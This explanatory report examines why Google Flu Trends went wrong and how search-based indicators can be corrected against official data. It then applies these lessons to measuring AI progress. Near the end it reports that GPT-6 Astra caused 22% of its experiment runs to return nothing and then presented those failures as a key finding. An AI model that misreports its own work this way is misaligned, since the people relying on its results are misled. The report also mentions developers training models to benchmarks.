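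The direct test is to count news stories separately and see whether searches follow the news or what they are meant to measure. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* (Cai and Sousa-Pinto, 2022) compared US searches about influenza with the CDC's figures and with the share of news stories that mentioned flu. In the year to January 2020, searches had a correlation of 0.90 with the CDC figures and 0.71 with the news. In the following year, the first of the COVID-19 pandemic, the correlation with the CDC figures fell to 0.64, while the correlation with the news was 0.75. Cai and Sousa-Pinto also used searches from the previous four years to predict searches in the pandemic year. Searches exceeded the predicted range in six of that year's weeks, all within three months of the first confirmed US case of COVID-19.

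This is reasonable but inconclusive evidence for a news effect. News coverage and searches rise and fall together even in a normal year, since both respond to flu. COVID-19 also causes fever and cough, which the CDC counts as flu-like illness, so the reference measure began to include COVID-19 cases in the same months. Searches were outside the predicted range in 21 weeks in New York and 5 in Texas, whereas a purely national scare should have affected the two states more equally.

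The timing of searches can help show whether illness or news coverage prompted them. Velichko and Mahmoud describe two ways in which searches for "loss of smell" could be connected to COVID-19 cases. An infected person may lose their sense of smell, search for it, and only later get a test, so searches come before reported cases. Or rising case numbers may lead to news stories that make healthy people curious, so searches come after reported cases. Earlier studies had found both orders.

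Velichko and Mahmoud first forecast cases from past cases alone, then measure how much the error falls when they add past searches. They also forecast searches with and without past cases. Adding searches for "loss of smell" reduced the error of case forecasts by about 10%. Adding past cases to the search forecasts mainly changed how the errors were distributed across forecast lengths. This favours the first account, though Velichko and Mahmoud warn that such results don't prove cause. A third factor, such as a change in testing, could affect both series.

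### Suggested searches and displayed diagnoses

A change to the search engine should produce a lasting jump in the ratio that starts on a particular date. The jump should appear in every region that received the change and mainly affect the searches that the new feature encourages. Lazer and colleagues pointed to two changes. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, so someone looking up flu might see a link to searches for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that people who searched for symptoms like "fever" and "cough" now saw possible diagnoses, which could prompt them to search for the difference between a cold and flu. If either feature produced extra flu searches, it would have raised Flu Trends' estimates without any change in illness.

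Their best argument against the news explanation is how long the problem lasted, since no news panic goes on for two years. The false early start of the 2012–13 season is also evidence against it, because Flu Trends put that start in late September, long before that winter's alarming headlines.

Lazer and colleagues also argue that the 2009 model had come through earlier scares, over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This argument is weaker than it looks because the engineers chose the model's queries using data from the bird flu scare and the first months of the pandemic, which favoured queries that behaved well at those times. Only the autumn of 2009 was a live test. The model passed it, since its estimates were somewhat too low despite the intense coverage.

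To connect the errors to the two features, Lazer and colleagues used Google Correlate, a public tool that found searches whose popularity followed a given series. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from flu closely followed Flu Trends' errors. But picking the best matches from a huge pool of searches can produce chance matches when explaining errors, just as it can when building a model. Matching the errors to changes in Google's search by date carries the same risk. Google's blog listed 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone, so almost any shift in the errors will have some change near it.

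By Cook and colleagues' count, cold and flu remedies made up only 4% of the 2009 model's search volume, so searches for them would have had to increase 26-fold to double the total on their own. Some treatment searches may have been in other categories, and the suggestions may have encouraged other flu searches too, but extra treatment searches still seem unlikely to have raised the total much. The displayed diagnoses could have affected more of the volume, since specific symptoms and general flu symptoms made up 69% of it. But they first appeared in February 2012, too late to explain the factor of 1.6 in the first week of January.

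Flu Trends peaked late, in mid-January 2013, the week after New York's governor declared a public health emergency over flu. A lasting change to the search engine would have raised the estimates for the whole season without moving the peak. Most plausibly, some lasting change had inflated the estimates since 2011, and news raised them further in January 2013. A change to the search engine is a good candidate for the earlier inflation, but nobody has proved that it was the cause.

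Google could have tested the idea directly by withholding the suggestions from a random half of users and comparing how often each half searched for flu. Outsiders couldn't run that test. In Bit by Bit, Matthew Salganik calls the algorithm a possible explanation for the breakdown, but one that was hard to assess. He also describes a pattern that outsiders could easily have misread, in which an oddly large number of Facebook users had about 20 friends. Facebook urged people to add friends until they reached 20, and the researchers who found the pattern knew about this policy.

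### Who falls ill and who searches

The same amount of illness can produce different numbers of searches depending on who is ill. Olson and colleagues point out that the 2009 pandemic affected an unusually young population and hit some regions much harder than others, and that Flu Trends did not record the patient's age or complaint. A parent might search on behalf of a sick child who lives in another state.

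*Survey Data and Human Computation for Improved Flu Tracking* (2020) suggests that how well flu searches indicate illness depends on who is searching. It compares the flu searches of people whose households did and did not report flu-like illness. Fathers made almost nine times as many flu searches when their children were ill as when the children were well, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 42. Mothers searched often in both cases, so their searches were a weaker sign of whether a child was sick.

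This cause should produce errors that differ between age groups or places, and an analyst can look for these differences by comparing the indicator with the reference measure within each group or place. The 2009 miss partly fits this pattern. Flu Trends was too low in all ten regions of the country, which suggests a general cause, but the shortfall was worst in places like New York where the wave was largest. Nobody could check whether the young patients were the reason without knowing the searchers' ages. A survey asking sick people whether they searched, and for whom, would supply the missing information.

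Changes in habits can also build up over many years. *Associations Between Online Search Trends and Outpatient Visits for Common Medical Symptoms* compares US searches for cough, sore throat and abdominal pain with doctor visits for the same symptoms from 2004 to 2019. Adjusted for population, searches rose two- to fivefold, while visits fell by about 40% for two of the three symptoms. If searches for a symptom double while visits fall by 40%, searches per visit more than triple. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is a rise of about 8% a year, enough for a four-year-old calibration to overestimate visits by almost 40%. Flu Trends would have drifted less because it used shares of all searches, but the fall in visits would still have affected it.

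### Deliberate manipulation

Manipulation requires someone who gains from moving the number. Lazer and colleagues cite polls based on Twitter, where campaigns and companies knew that journalists were watching and used various tactics to make their candidate or product trend. Manipulation typically shows up as a sudden rise from a few accounts, often in nearly identical wording, at a time when somebody benefits. The system's owner can test for it by checking whether a few accounts produce most of the activity. An outsider can compare traces that are publicly known to count toward the indicator with similar traces that are not, since a manipulator has no reason to inflate the second group.

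Lazer and colleagues saw no sign of manipulation in Flu Trends, and it is hard to think of anyone who would have benefited from two years of slightly inflated flu estimates. Keeping the queries secret protected the indicator against manipulation, but it made every other cause of lost accuracy harder to investigate.

### What the secret queries leave open

Google never published the 45 queries in its original model. With the list and the weekly counts, outsiders could remove the seasonal pattern from each query's counts and see how much of the 2009 miss came from searches that had tracked winter rather than flu. Olson and colleagues say this secrecy is one reason they could not identify the cause of the errors or recommend improvements.

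The 45 queries would not settle the argument about 2012–13, because a different model produced those estimates. Outsiders would need the roughly 160 queries of the 2009 model to see which ones Google's suggestions promoted and whether those rose more than the others after June 2011. Lazer and colleagues tried to get around this with Google Correlate, but it returned none of the example queries Google had given in its papers. It also offered only national data, whereas the engineers had selected queries by region. Even a full list would leave some doubt, since only Google knows which users saw which suggestions.

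### Changes in the data source

Most researchers now get search data from Google Trends, a public service that reports a search's popularity on a scale from 0 to 100. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) lists changes in 2011, 2016 and 2022 to how the service collects data or assigns searches to places. The 2011 change came in the same year as the suggested searches. Flu Trends used Google's internal logs, and no one outside the company knows whether the change affected those too.

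Google Trends also reports a zero when a search is too rare to pass a privacy threshold, so a zero means few searches rather than none. Djorno and colleagues repeatedly downloaded figures for the same 161 flu-related keywords in 52 locations. Zeros made up 64% of the values on 11 February 2024, 84% two weeks later and 87% on 21 April. The data went back to 2004, and past searches can't become rarer, so the service must have changed. In a test, forecasts of flu hospitalisations were worse with the uncleaned search data than with no search data.

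The simplest test for this kind of change is to download data for the same past period again and compare it with a saved copy of the first download. Official notices are not a reliable substitute. Google announced the 2022 change to Google Health Trends by email, and the service's documentation still didn't mention it when Myburgh wrote about the change months later.

Sometimes the source stops providing data. Google Correlate closed in 2019, but according to *Machine Learning for Infectious Disease Risk Prediction* (2023) it had provided no data after 28 March 2015, so the tool kept working for four years on outdated data. Djorno and colleagues still had to start from keywords that other researchers had found with it in 2009 and 2010. The symptom-search signals that Delphi Epidata distributed stopped updating after 16 November 2025. If software fills the gap with zeros or repeats the last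 value, the missing data can be mistaken for low or unchanged activity, so it is worth checking the date of the newest real observation.

### Chatbots and symptom searches

People with a cough can now ask a chatbot instead of a search engine. *Rising LLM Use Undermines Search-Based Indicators of Respiratory Hospitalizations* (Xu, Du and Gardner, 2026) reports that, across US states, rising use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, is consistently associated with less accurate predictions of respiratory hospitalisations from Google symptom searches.

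Displacement is an obvious explanation, but it weakens prediction only if the share of sick people who move to chatbots varies over time or between groups, or if the people who still search are less typical of those who end up in hospital. Both are plausible while a technology is spreading. If a steady one-fifth of sick people in every state moved, searches would fall by a fifth and recalibration would restore the predictions.

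Google's AI summaries may reduce follow-up searches, although the first search is still counted. In a July 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, cited in EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*, 65% of people who use search engines for medical questions said they had seen AI-generated answers at the top of the results. Chatbots can also lead to new searches. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reports that 42% of users looked for more information online or elsewhere to verify a chatbot's answer.

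Evidence on general web browsing is mixed. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) followed a US panel from 2019 to 2024 and compared people who adopted chatbots at different times. Adoption coincided with a sustained increase in the number of different websites they visited. By contrast, *The slow death of search engines* (2025) cites an Apple executive's statement that use of Google had declined for the first time in 22 years. Neither source covers symptom searches, which may behave differently.

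The data source also changed while chatbots were spreading, with extra zeros in early 2024 and an outage that summer. Comparing states, as Xu and colleagues do, helps somewhat because a change at Google affects all of them at once. But privacy zeros are more common where there are fewer searches, so they would affect some states more than others. A stronger test would be to follow the same people before and after they start using chatbots and record where they look for information when they fall ill. Until someone does that, chatbots remain a likely but unproven cause of the weaker predictions.

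### Causes, signs and tests

| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference measure has changed | The gap opens when testing, reporting or visits to the doctor change | Compare with a second reference measure, such as laboratory results |
| Chance or seasonal matches | Good fit in ordinary seasons, failure at the first unusual one | Remove the season from both series and correlate the remainder; repeat the selection on an unrelated target |
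| Burst of news | Short spike in many places at once, strongest for the name of the disease | Compare with a separate count of news stories; test which series comes first |
| Change to the search engine | Lasting jump from one date, mainly in searches that the new feature encourages | Match dates against a log of changes; withhold the feature from a random group of users |
| Change in who falls ill or who searches | Errors differ by age or place, or grow slowly over years | Compare group by group; survey sick people about their searches |
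| Manipulation | Sudden rise from few accounts when somebody stands to gain | Check how concentrated the activity is; compare with similar traces that are not known to count |
| Change in data collection | Unrelated searches shift together; past values change | Download the same past period again; check a control series |
| Withdrawal of the source | Values stop, freeze or turn to zero | Check the date of the newest real observation |
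| Move to chatbots | Predictions weaken most where chatbot use grows fastest | Follow the same people before and after they adopt chatbots |

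## Correcting an indicator against slower official data

An analyst can often correct an indicator without knowing why it went wrong. Nobody has settled what caused Flu Trends to overshoot in 2012–13, but the CDC published its own figure a week or two after each estimate, and Lazer and colleagues found that one week's error helped to predict the next week's. Anyone who compared the two series every week could have removed much of the error before the press reported it.

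### The correction loop

The analyst repeats these steps each time an official figure comes out:

1. Save the new official figure and the latest trace estimate, with the date on which each appeared.
2. Fit a regression to a recent stretch of weeks, such as the past two years. The regression finds the weights that best reproduce each week's official figure from the official figures of earlier weeks and the trace for the week itself.
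3. Apply those weights to the latest official figures and this week's trace to get a nowcast.
4. When the next official figure arrives, add that week to the stretch, drop the oldest week and fit the regression again. Statisticians call this a moving window.
5. Compare the saved nowcasts with the official figures, and check that they beat a naive baseline that had only the same data to work with.

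The simplest correction uses a single ratio. Suppose the trace gave estimates of 3.0% and 3.3% for the past two weeks, and the official figures turned out to be 2.0% and 2.2%. Both times the official figure was two-thirds of the estimate. This week the trace gives 3.9%, so the corrected nowcast is 3.9 × 2/3 = 2.6%. The correction works whatever the reason the trace runs high, provided that the cause was already present in the past two weeks and hasn't changed since.

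A burst of news breaks that condition. Suppose flu is at 2.6% this week, but an alarming report makes people search a third more. The trace now gives 5.2%, and the correction turns this into 3.5%. The nowcast is too high by the full third that the news added, because the burst doesn't appear in the past two weeks.

The burst also causes an error after it ends. Once the official 2.6% arrives, the latest two ratios are 2/3 and 1/2, which average 0.58. If flu stays at 2.6% and the trace falls back to 3.9%, the next nowcast is 2.3%, which is too low. A longer window reduces the effect of one odd week, but it also slows the correction for lasting changes. With a 104-week average, a sudden permanent shift in the trace is only half corrected after a year.

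Giving some weight to past official figures reduces the error caused by a burst. If the nowcast is the midpoint between last week's official 2.2% and the corrected trace, it comes to 2.8% in the week of the burst instead of 3.5%, much closer to the truth. But without the burst, the midpoint would have been too low at 2.4%, while the corrected trace alone would have been right. Using past figures therefore dampens false surges but also slows the response to real ones. The regression sets the weights that would have worked best within the window, which may not suit the week ahead.

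### Correcting Google Flu Trends

Lazer and colleagues compared estimates for weeks they had not used for fitting. Flu Trends had a mean absolute error of 0.486 percentage points, while a model built from older CDC figures and the time of year had an error of 0.311. Adding Flu Trends and its recent errors to that model reduced the error to 0.232. The combined model was the most accurate, but about two-thirds of its improvement over Flu Trends came from the CDC figures and the time of year alone.

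An even simpler correction gave a similar picture. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, started from last week's official figure and used Flu Trends only to estimate the change since then:

nowcast = p × (1 + c × g)

Here p is last week's official figure as the CDC first published it, g is the relative change in Flu Trends from last week to this week, and c is a constant. If Flu Trends is twice as high as it should be in both weeks, g stays the same, so a constant proportional error cancels out. The best fit for 2010 to 2013 was c = 0.65, so a 10% rise in Flu Trends corresponded to a 6.5% rise in the official figure.

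Over those 147 weeks, Flu Trends' squared errors totaled 177.4. Repeating the previous week's official figure cut the total to 17.0, and the formula cut it to 12.1. In the 2012–13 season, Flu Trends put the peak 74% too high and three weeks late, while the corrected peak was 2% too low and one week late. Martin and colleagues chose the formula after the event, but data from before that season would have given almost the same constant, 0.66, so someone using the formula in September 2012 would have avoided the overshoot.

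However, the constant rose to 1.1 when it was refitted to the model that Google introduced in 2013, and it ranged from 0.35 to 1.0 across the ten health regions. The old value still improved the new model's estimates, though less than the new value did. Anyone correcting an indicator should record when its provider changes versions, because each version may need its own correction.

How much history to fit is a separate choice. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) fitted models to moving windows of four lengths to make nowcasts for January 2010 to September 2013. They compared a model that used past official figures with one that also used Flu Trends. The table gives the median size of the error in percentage points.

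| Window | Official figures only | With Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.137 | 0.082 |
| 8 weeks | 0.094 | 0.069 |
| 16 weeks | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| 32 weeks | 0.095 | 0.067 |

Adding Flu Trends cut the mean absolute error by 52.7% with the four-week window, 21.3% with the 16-week window and 16.0% with the 32-week window. A percentage improvement means little unless the reader knows how good the baseline was. Four weeks are too few to fit such a model well, so the four-week version using only official data was poor and easy to improve on. Even with Flu Trends, the four-week nowcasts were the worst of all by median error.

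### ARGO

Because Flu Trends published a single number, outsiders could scale it up or down but couldn't give more weight to some searches than to others. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, went back to the individual searches. Their model, whose name stands for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data", is

yₜ = μ + (α₁yₜ₋₁ + … + α₅₂yₜ₋₅₂) + (β₁X₁,ₜ + … + β₁₀₀X₁₀₀,ₜ) + εₜ

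Here yₜ is the logit of the CDC's percentage in week t. The first bracket contains the official figures for the previous 52 weeks, each with its own weight α, so the model can use data from both last week and last winter. The second contains the log popularity of 100 searches in week t, each with its own weight β. The constant is μ and the error is εₜ.

Every week the model refits all these weights to the latest 104 weeks. With more weights than weeks, ordinary regression could match the past perfectly in endless ways, most of them useless for the future. ARGO therefore minimises

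sum of squared errors + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the α and β weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A search keeps a weight only if it reduces the errors by more than the penalty it adds, and most weights end up at exactly zero. On average ARGO kept 14 of the 100 searches in any week. The list that Yang and colleagues drew up from data before the 2009 pandemic included "basketball standings" and "march vacation", and the model often gave such terms no weight.

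From March 2009 to July 2015, ARGO's mean absolute error was 35% lower than the error from repeating the previous week's official figure. The final version of Flu Trends had an error 83% higher than that same baseline. Yang and colleagues made each estimate from earlier data only, but they designed the method in 2015, knowing how Flu Trends had failed. Lampos, Miller and colleagues, some of them from Google's Flu Trends team, arrived at a similar correction in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (2015) by adding past official figures to a model based on searches.

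ARGO made both of the mistakes in the worked example. When the new flu strain appeared out of season in spring 2009, past figures made its estimate too low. The model gave more weight to searches the following week. At the height of the 2012–13 season, a surge in searches made ARGO overshoot the true peak, but refitting quickly corrected it. It missed the peak by one week, compared with about four for Flu Trends.

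### Figures that nobody had at the time

*Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* (Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky, 2019) shows that the CDC's revisions have changed its first releases by up to 25% in either direction. Even small revisions can shift the timing of a season's peak. In May 2015, the official data for one region put that winter's peak in late January, at 5.22%. By March 2018, the revised data put it in the week of 21 December, at 5.25%.

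A fair test must give each method the version of the official data available on the day of the nowcast, then score the result against the final figure. Many early evaluations gave the baseline method the final figures from the start. Kandula and Shaman mainly criticize the critics of Flu Trends, including Lazer and colleagues, for this.

In *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting*, Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski (2014) predicted each week's flu level from the previous three official figures, with and without an estimate from Twitter messages. They ran the test with vintages, the figures available at the time, and again with final figures, which include later revisions. The model using only official data had a 42% larger error with the vintages than with the final figures. Adding Twitter reduced the error by 29.6% with the vintages but by only 6.09% with the final figures, so testing with final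 figures hid most of Twitter's benefit.

Yang and colleagues ran their comparison both ways as well. Converted into percentage points, their mean absolute errors are:

| Method | Tested with final figures | Tested with vintages |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's official figure | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Last three official figures | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Flu Trends alone | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Flu Trends and last three official figures | 0.18 | 0.20 |
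| ARGO | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The methods that relied only on official data lost the most accuracy. Flu Trends on its own lost none, because it didn't use recent official figures as an input, but it was still the least accurate method in the table. Using vintages therefore strengthens the case for adding search data to the official series, but Flu Trends is still a poor replacement for that series.

Revised data can also make a new method look better than it is, if its rivals had to work in real time. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) examines a flu forecast that Google produced after the event, which appeared to beat the CDC's live ensemble, a combination of many teams' forecasts. It finds that Google's relative advantage was greatest, at 31%, where the CDC later revised the last data point by a quarter or more. A single forecast date, 28 December 2024,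 accounted for 28% of the total difference. The live forecasters had started from unreliable figures that week, while the retrospective forecast could use the corrected ones.

### Whether the searches were worth having

Kandula and Shaman argue that the public judged Flu Trends as a replacement for official surveillance, when its builders meant it as a supplement. They corrected its estimates with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, using the latest three official figures as they stood at the time and the latest four Flu Trends estimates. Across the country and its ten health regions, the correction reduced the mean squared error of Flu Trends by 44%, excluding the 2012–13 season. For that season, they report a reduction of 80% in their summary and 89% in their detailed results.

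These percentages show that the correction worked, but they compare Flu Trends with itself. To find out whether the searches added anything, the corrected estimates have to compete with a forecast from official data alone. Kandula and Shaman report that too, again as mean squared errors:

| Season | Official data alone | Flu Trends, uncorrected | Flu Trends, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.317 | 0.546 | 0.214 |
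| 2011–12 | 0.187 | 0.355 | 0.152 |
| 2012–13 | 0.431 | 5.753 | 0.617 |
| 2013–14 | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.221 |
| 2014–15 | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.268 |

The corrected estimates were better than estimates made without search data in four seasons out of five, by 29% on average in those four. In 2012–13 the correction prevented a very large error, but ignoring the searches would have worked better still. Including that season reduces the average gain to about 10%.

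Kandula and Shaman also write that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first release for the same week. Their figures don't support this. Outside 2012–13, the mean squared error was 0.143 for the first releases and 0.215 for the corrected estimates. The corrected estimates did beat 0.301, which seems to be the error of the forecast from earlier official data. Their advantage over the first releases was being available about a week sooner.

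Other tests are less favourable to Flu Trends. When Paul and colleagues added it to the last three official figures, the error stayed at 0.20 points in 2011–12, rose from 0.30 to 0.45 in 2012–13, and fell from 0.32 to 0.28 in 2013–14. They fitted each season's weights on the other two seasons and kept them fixed, so their correction couldn't adapt as the overshoot developed. That may explain why they found more harm than Kandula and Shaman did.

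All these studies used fairly simple forecasts as the baseline, and a better forecast might have less to gain. Osthus and colleagues therefore started with a model that had outperformed every entrant in two of the CDC's annual forecasting contests without internet data. They tested three versions of it on five seasons: one with no nowcast for the latest week, one with a nowcast from Google searches, and one with the true final figure, which no real forecaster could have had. They scored each version from 0 to 1, roughly the typical probability that its forecasts gave to the right answer or one close to it.

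The scores were 0.368 without a nowcast, 0.402 with the searches and 0.442 with perfect knowledge. The searches brought a little under half of the maximum possible improvement from a nowcast. A difference of that size separated first place from seventh in one recent contest with 30 models. But in December and early January, when flu usually climbs fastest, the searches made the short-term forecasts worse. They also did little to improve forecasts of when the season would peak and how high.

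Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that using last week's figure as the estimate beat Flu Trends, and concluded that simple rules can outdo big data. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, objects that they conflate simplicity with adaptability. The evidence on ARGO supports Castle's objection. ARGO is complex, but it refits every week, and its error was smaller than that from using last week's figure in every season that Yang and colleagues examined.

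The two sides of the dispute are mostly answering different questions. Flu Trends on its own was worse than free official data. Adding it to a model that was continually refitted usually reduced the error by roughly a fifth to a quarter, though in an occasional season it made the estimates worse. The gain also depends on how late the official figures are. Paul and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies favoured Flu Trends by assuming a delay of two weeks when the real delay was one. Digital traces can help more where official figures take months.

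### Cleaning the traces first

Google Trends has become a poorer source than the logs behind Flu Trends, and its data contain many more zeros than they used to. Djorno and colleagues tested whether cleaning the data could make up for this. They forecast weekly flu hospitalisations one week ahead, refitting on a moving 104-week window.

Google Trends reports a zero when search volume falls below a privacy threshold, so the first step was to combine rare searches. In Tennessee, the series for "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were 96%, 63% and 86% zeros. Adding the three downloaded series together left 60% zeros. Requesting the volume of searches for any of the three terms left only 40%, because the combined volume passed the threshold more often. A computer grouped the searches by how closely they rose and fell together.

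The second step smoothed out random noise using only past weeks, since many common smoothing methods also use later weeks, which aren't available in real time. The third step subtracted long-term trends. The table gives the mean squared error relative to a forecast without search data, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Search data | National | States |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Combined | 0.51 | 0.90 |
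| Combined and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Combined, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Raw search data raised the mean squared error by 54% nationally and 22% at state level, while fully cleaned data cut it by 58% and 24%. Squaring makes these changes look larger. The cuts are about 35% and 13% in root mean square error, which is in the original units.

The test covered only two seasons, and the national result is uncertain. One significance test found no clear difference in average error (p = 0.37), while another found a barely significant advantage for the cleaned data (p = 0.044). The state results are stronger, with improvements in 88% of states, but flu rises in most states at about the same time, so they are far from independent trials. The raw data also contained many more searches to choose from, so chance matches may explain part of their poor performance.

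Another way to clean an indicator is to choose better searches at the start. When Yang and colleagues drew up a new list using data that included the 2009 pandemic, the sports and holiday searches dropped out. Flu had arrived outside winter, so searches that only followed winter no longer matched it. *Learning from pandemics* sorts search terms into clusters by their behaviour during the 2009 pandemic and tests them on six later flu seasons, in which one cluster gave better nowcasts than all the terms together.

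Cleaning the data beforehand can reduce the effect of a news burst, which correction against official data does not remove. The Twitter estimate that Paul and colleagues used came from software that tried to separate messages by people who had flu from messages by people who were only talking about it. In 2012–13, using Flu Trends raised the error of their forecasts by half, while using the Twitter estimate lowered it from 0.30 to 0.21. The record covers only three seasons, but the result fits the idea that removing the chatter beforehand works better than correcting for it afterwards. Searches are harder to clean this way because a query such as "flu symptoms" contains much less information than a sentence about being ill in bed.

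### A reference measure that keeps arriving

All of these repairs need a reference measure that continues to be published, and they reproduce its faults. In 2012–13 the CDC's percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness peaked in Christmas week, so an indicator perfectly corrected to match it would have peaked then too. Martin and colleagues point out that this peak may partly have been an artefact, because people go to the doctor less for other reasons over the holidays, which raises the percentage. The number of flu-like visits peaked two weeks later.

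The reference measure can also change. In 2021 the CDC's forecasting contest switched from doctor visits to hospital admissions, which hospitals didn't have to report until February 2022. Weights fitted to doctor visits don't carry over to admissions. To get a long enough series, Djorno and colleagues used admissions data that had been extended back to 2012 using older surveillance data and other researchers' methods.

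The length of the official series is a serious constraint outside flu. ARGO is fitted to 104 weeks of data, and the first of those weeks needs the 52 weeks before it, so the method requires three years of weekly official figures before its first nowcast. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which extends the method to eight Latin American countries, also calibrates on two years of weekly data. If the official series were quarterly, collecting 104 observations would take 26 years. An analyst with few official figures has to use a much simpler correction, perhaps a single ratio, and accept that it will respond slowly.

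If the official figures stop, the analyst can keep applying the last set of weights, but those weights become a fixed calibration like the one Flu Trends used after 2009. The weekly nowcasts can continue, but nobody will be able to measure their error.

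## Deciding what an AI-progress indicator measures and what can check it

Every correction to Flu Trends relied on an agency that had defined one quantity, the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and published it weekly. "AI progress" has no such definition, and people use the phrase for at least five different things. An indicator that tracks one of them may be useless for the others.

### Five targets

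| Target | Question | Possible reference measure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the best AI systems do? | Real work that people grade by hand |
| Adoption | How many people and organisations use AI, how often and for what? | Representative surveys |
| Automation of AI research | How much of the work of building AI do AI systems do, and how much faster does it go as a result? | Controlled trials; investigations inside AI companies |
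| Economic effect | How does AI change output, jobs and wages? | Controlled trials for particular tasks; official statistics for whole economies |
| Public attention | How much do people read, search and talk about AI? | Representative surveys |

Suppose an AI company makes last year's chatbot free, and its weekly users double from 10 million to 20 million. Adoption has clearly risen, but the increase isn't evidence of greater capability, because the model is the same. The company's researchers already had the model, so their work is no more automated than it was. Any economic effect depends on what the new users do with the chatbot. If they only ask for bedtime stories, a country's output would hardly change. Public attention may also be flat, if most of the new users found the chatbot inside an app they already had.

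If the company trains a much better model but keeps it for its own staff, capability rises, and research may speed up, while the user count doesn't change. Something close to this already happens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the recent acceleration in AI progress becomes clear only when the data include unreleased models that companies use internally.

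### The argument from flu

The case for distrusting an old AI indicator can be set out in four steps:

1. Someone observed the link between the indicator and its target in a past period.
2. That link depends on who acts, how they act and what the system records.
3. AI progress changes who acts, how they act and what systems record.
4. So nobody can assume that the old link still holds.

Many AI indicators have nothing comparable to the 1,152 data points on which Google's engineers could observe the link between searches and flu. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks built from paid digital work and expect progress on them to accompany real usefulness. That expectation is sensible, but it is no substitute for measuring how closely the two are linked. Strictly speaking, an indicator without that calibration can't decay, because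 nobody established how accurate it was in the first place.

At least for digital traces, the claim about what the link depends on follows from the product formula. It applies less neatly to benchmarks because an evaluator controls the test, but AI developers' actions also affect the link. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that developers sometimes train a model to a benchmark. If they do this more than they used to, the same score becomes less informative.

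Whether AI progress changes all three things has to be checked for each series, since the answer may differ. It clearly changed all three when METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to repeat a trial of AI coding tools: some developers refused to take part, others changed which tasks they submitted, and the recorded working times became unreliable. Such changes damage an indicator only when they are uneven or still under way, as with the move from search engines to chatbots.

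The conclusion is only that an old link needs checking. The link may still hold, and if it doesn't, the indicator could now read too high or too low. This conclusion doesn't depend on Flu Trends being typical. Famous failures attract more papers than indicators that keep working, so the flu case can't tell us how often indicators decay. It does show how large an error can grow while the correlation still looks good.

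### Benchmarks and the missing unit

Benchmarks can measure a narrow capability almost directly. A model that solves a maths problem has shown that it can solve that problem, whereas a search for "flu symptoms" is a by-product of illness. If the answers haven't leaked into a model's training data, its score closely measures how well it can answer questions like those on the test.

But hardly anyone cares about the test for its own sake. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, describes two links, one from the score to the skill that the test covers and another from that skill to the ability people want to know about. Even if both links are loose, a higher score is some evidence of a better model, but it can't show how much better unless both links are almost exact. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test has scored 50% more than someone who gets 4, yet it would be absurd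 to call them 50% better at maths.

The main difference between tracking flu and tracking AI progress is that AI capability has no agreed unit. The CDC's figure was an imperfect measure of flu, but 4% of visits was twice 2%, and an estimate could be one percentage point too high. Nobody can calculate a mean absolute error for an AI capability indicator. An analyst can check little more than whether two measures rank the models in the same order.

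AI capability has no official data series either. Research groups and AI companies produce the measurements and replace them when they become too easy for the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Lewis adds that test designers tend to pick questions that distinguish between the models available at the time, so the tests change along with the capabilities they measure.

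Recalibration could fix AI indicators as it fixed search data, but only for targets that have a regular reference measure. ARGO, which turned Google searches into a useful nowcast, needed three years of weekly official figures before its first estimate. AI adoption could have such a measure, and so could parts of AI's economic effect.

People could at least agree on a convention for measuring capability. The CDC's figure was also a convention, since it counted symptoms rather than infections. It was so useful because the agency kept to the same definition and published on schedule. A fixed set of real tasks, graded by the same rules every quarter, would give people something to recalibrate capability indicators against. It still wouldn't show whether a rise from 40 to 50 is as big an advance as a rise from 80 to 90.

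### Grading real work by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has tried something like this with its own work. In the round it published in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the output against the standards it expects of human employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65% of the grading criteria.

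Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work from a person, and the models may have met mostly the easier items. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who knows the field will notice such a mistake, but an automatic checker that looks for a completed experiment and a stated finding might well miss it.

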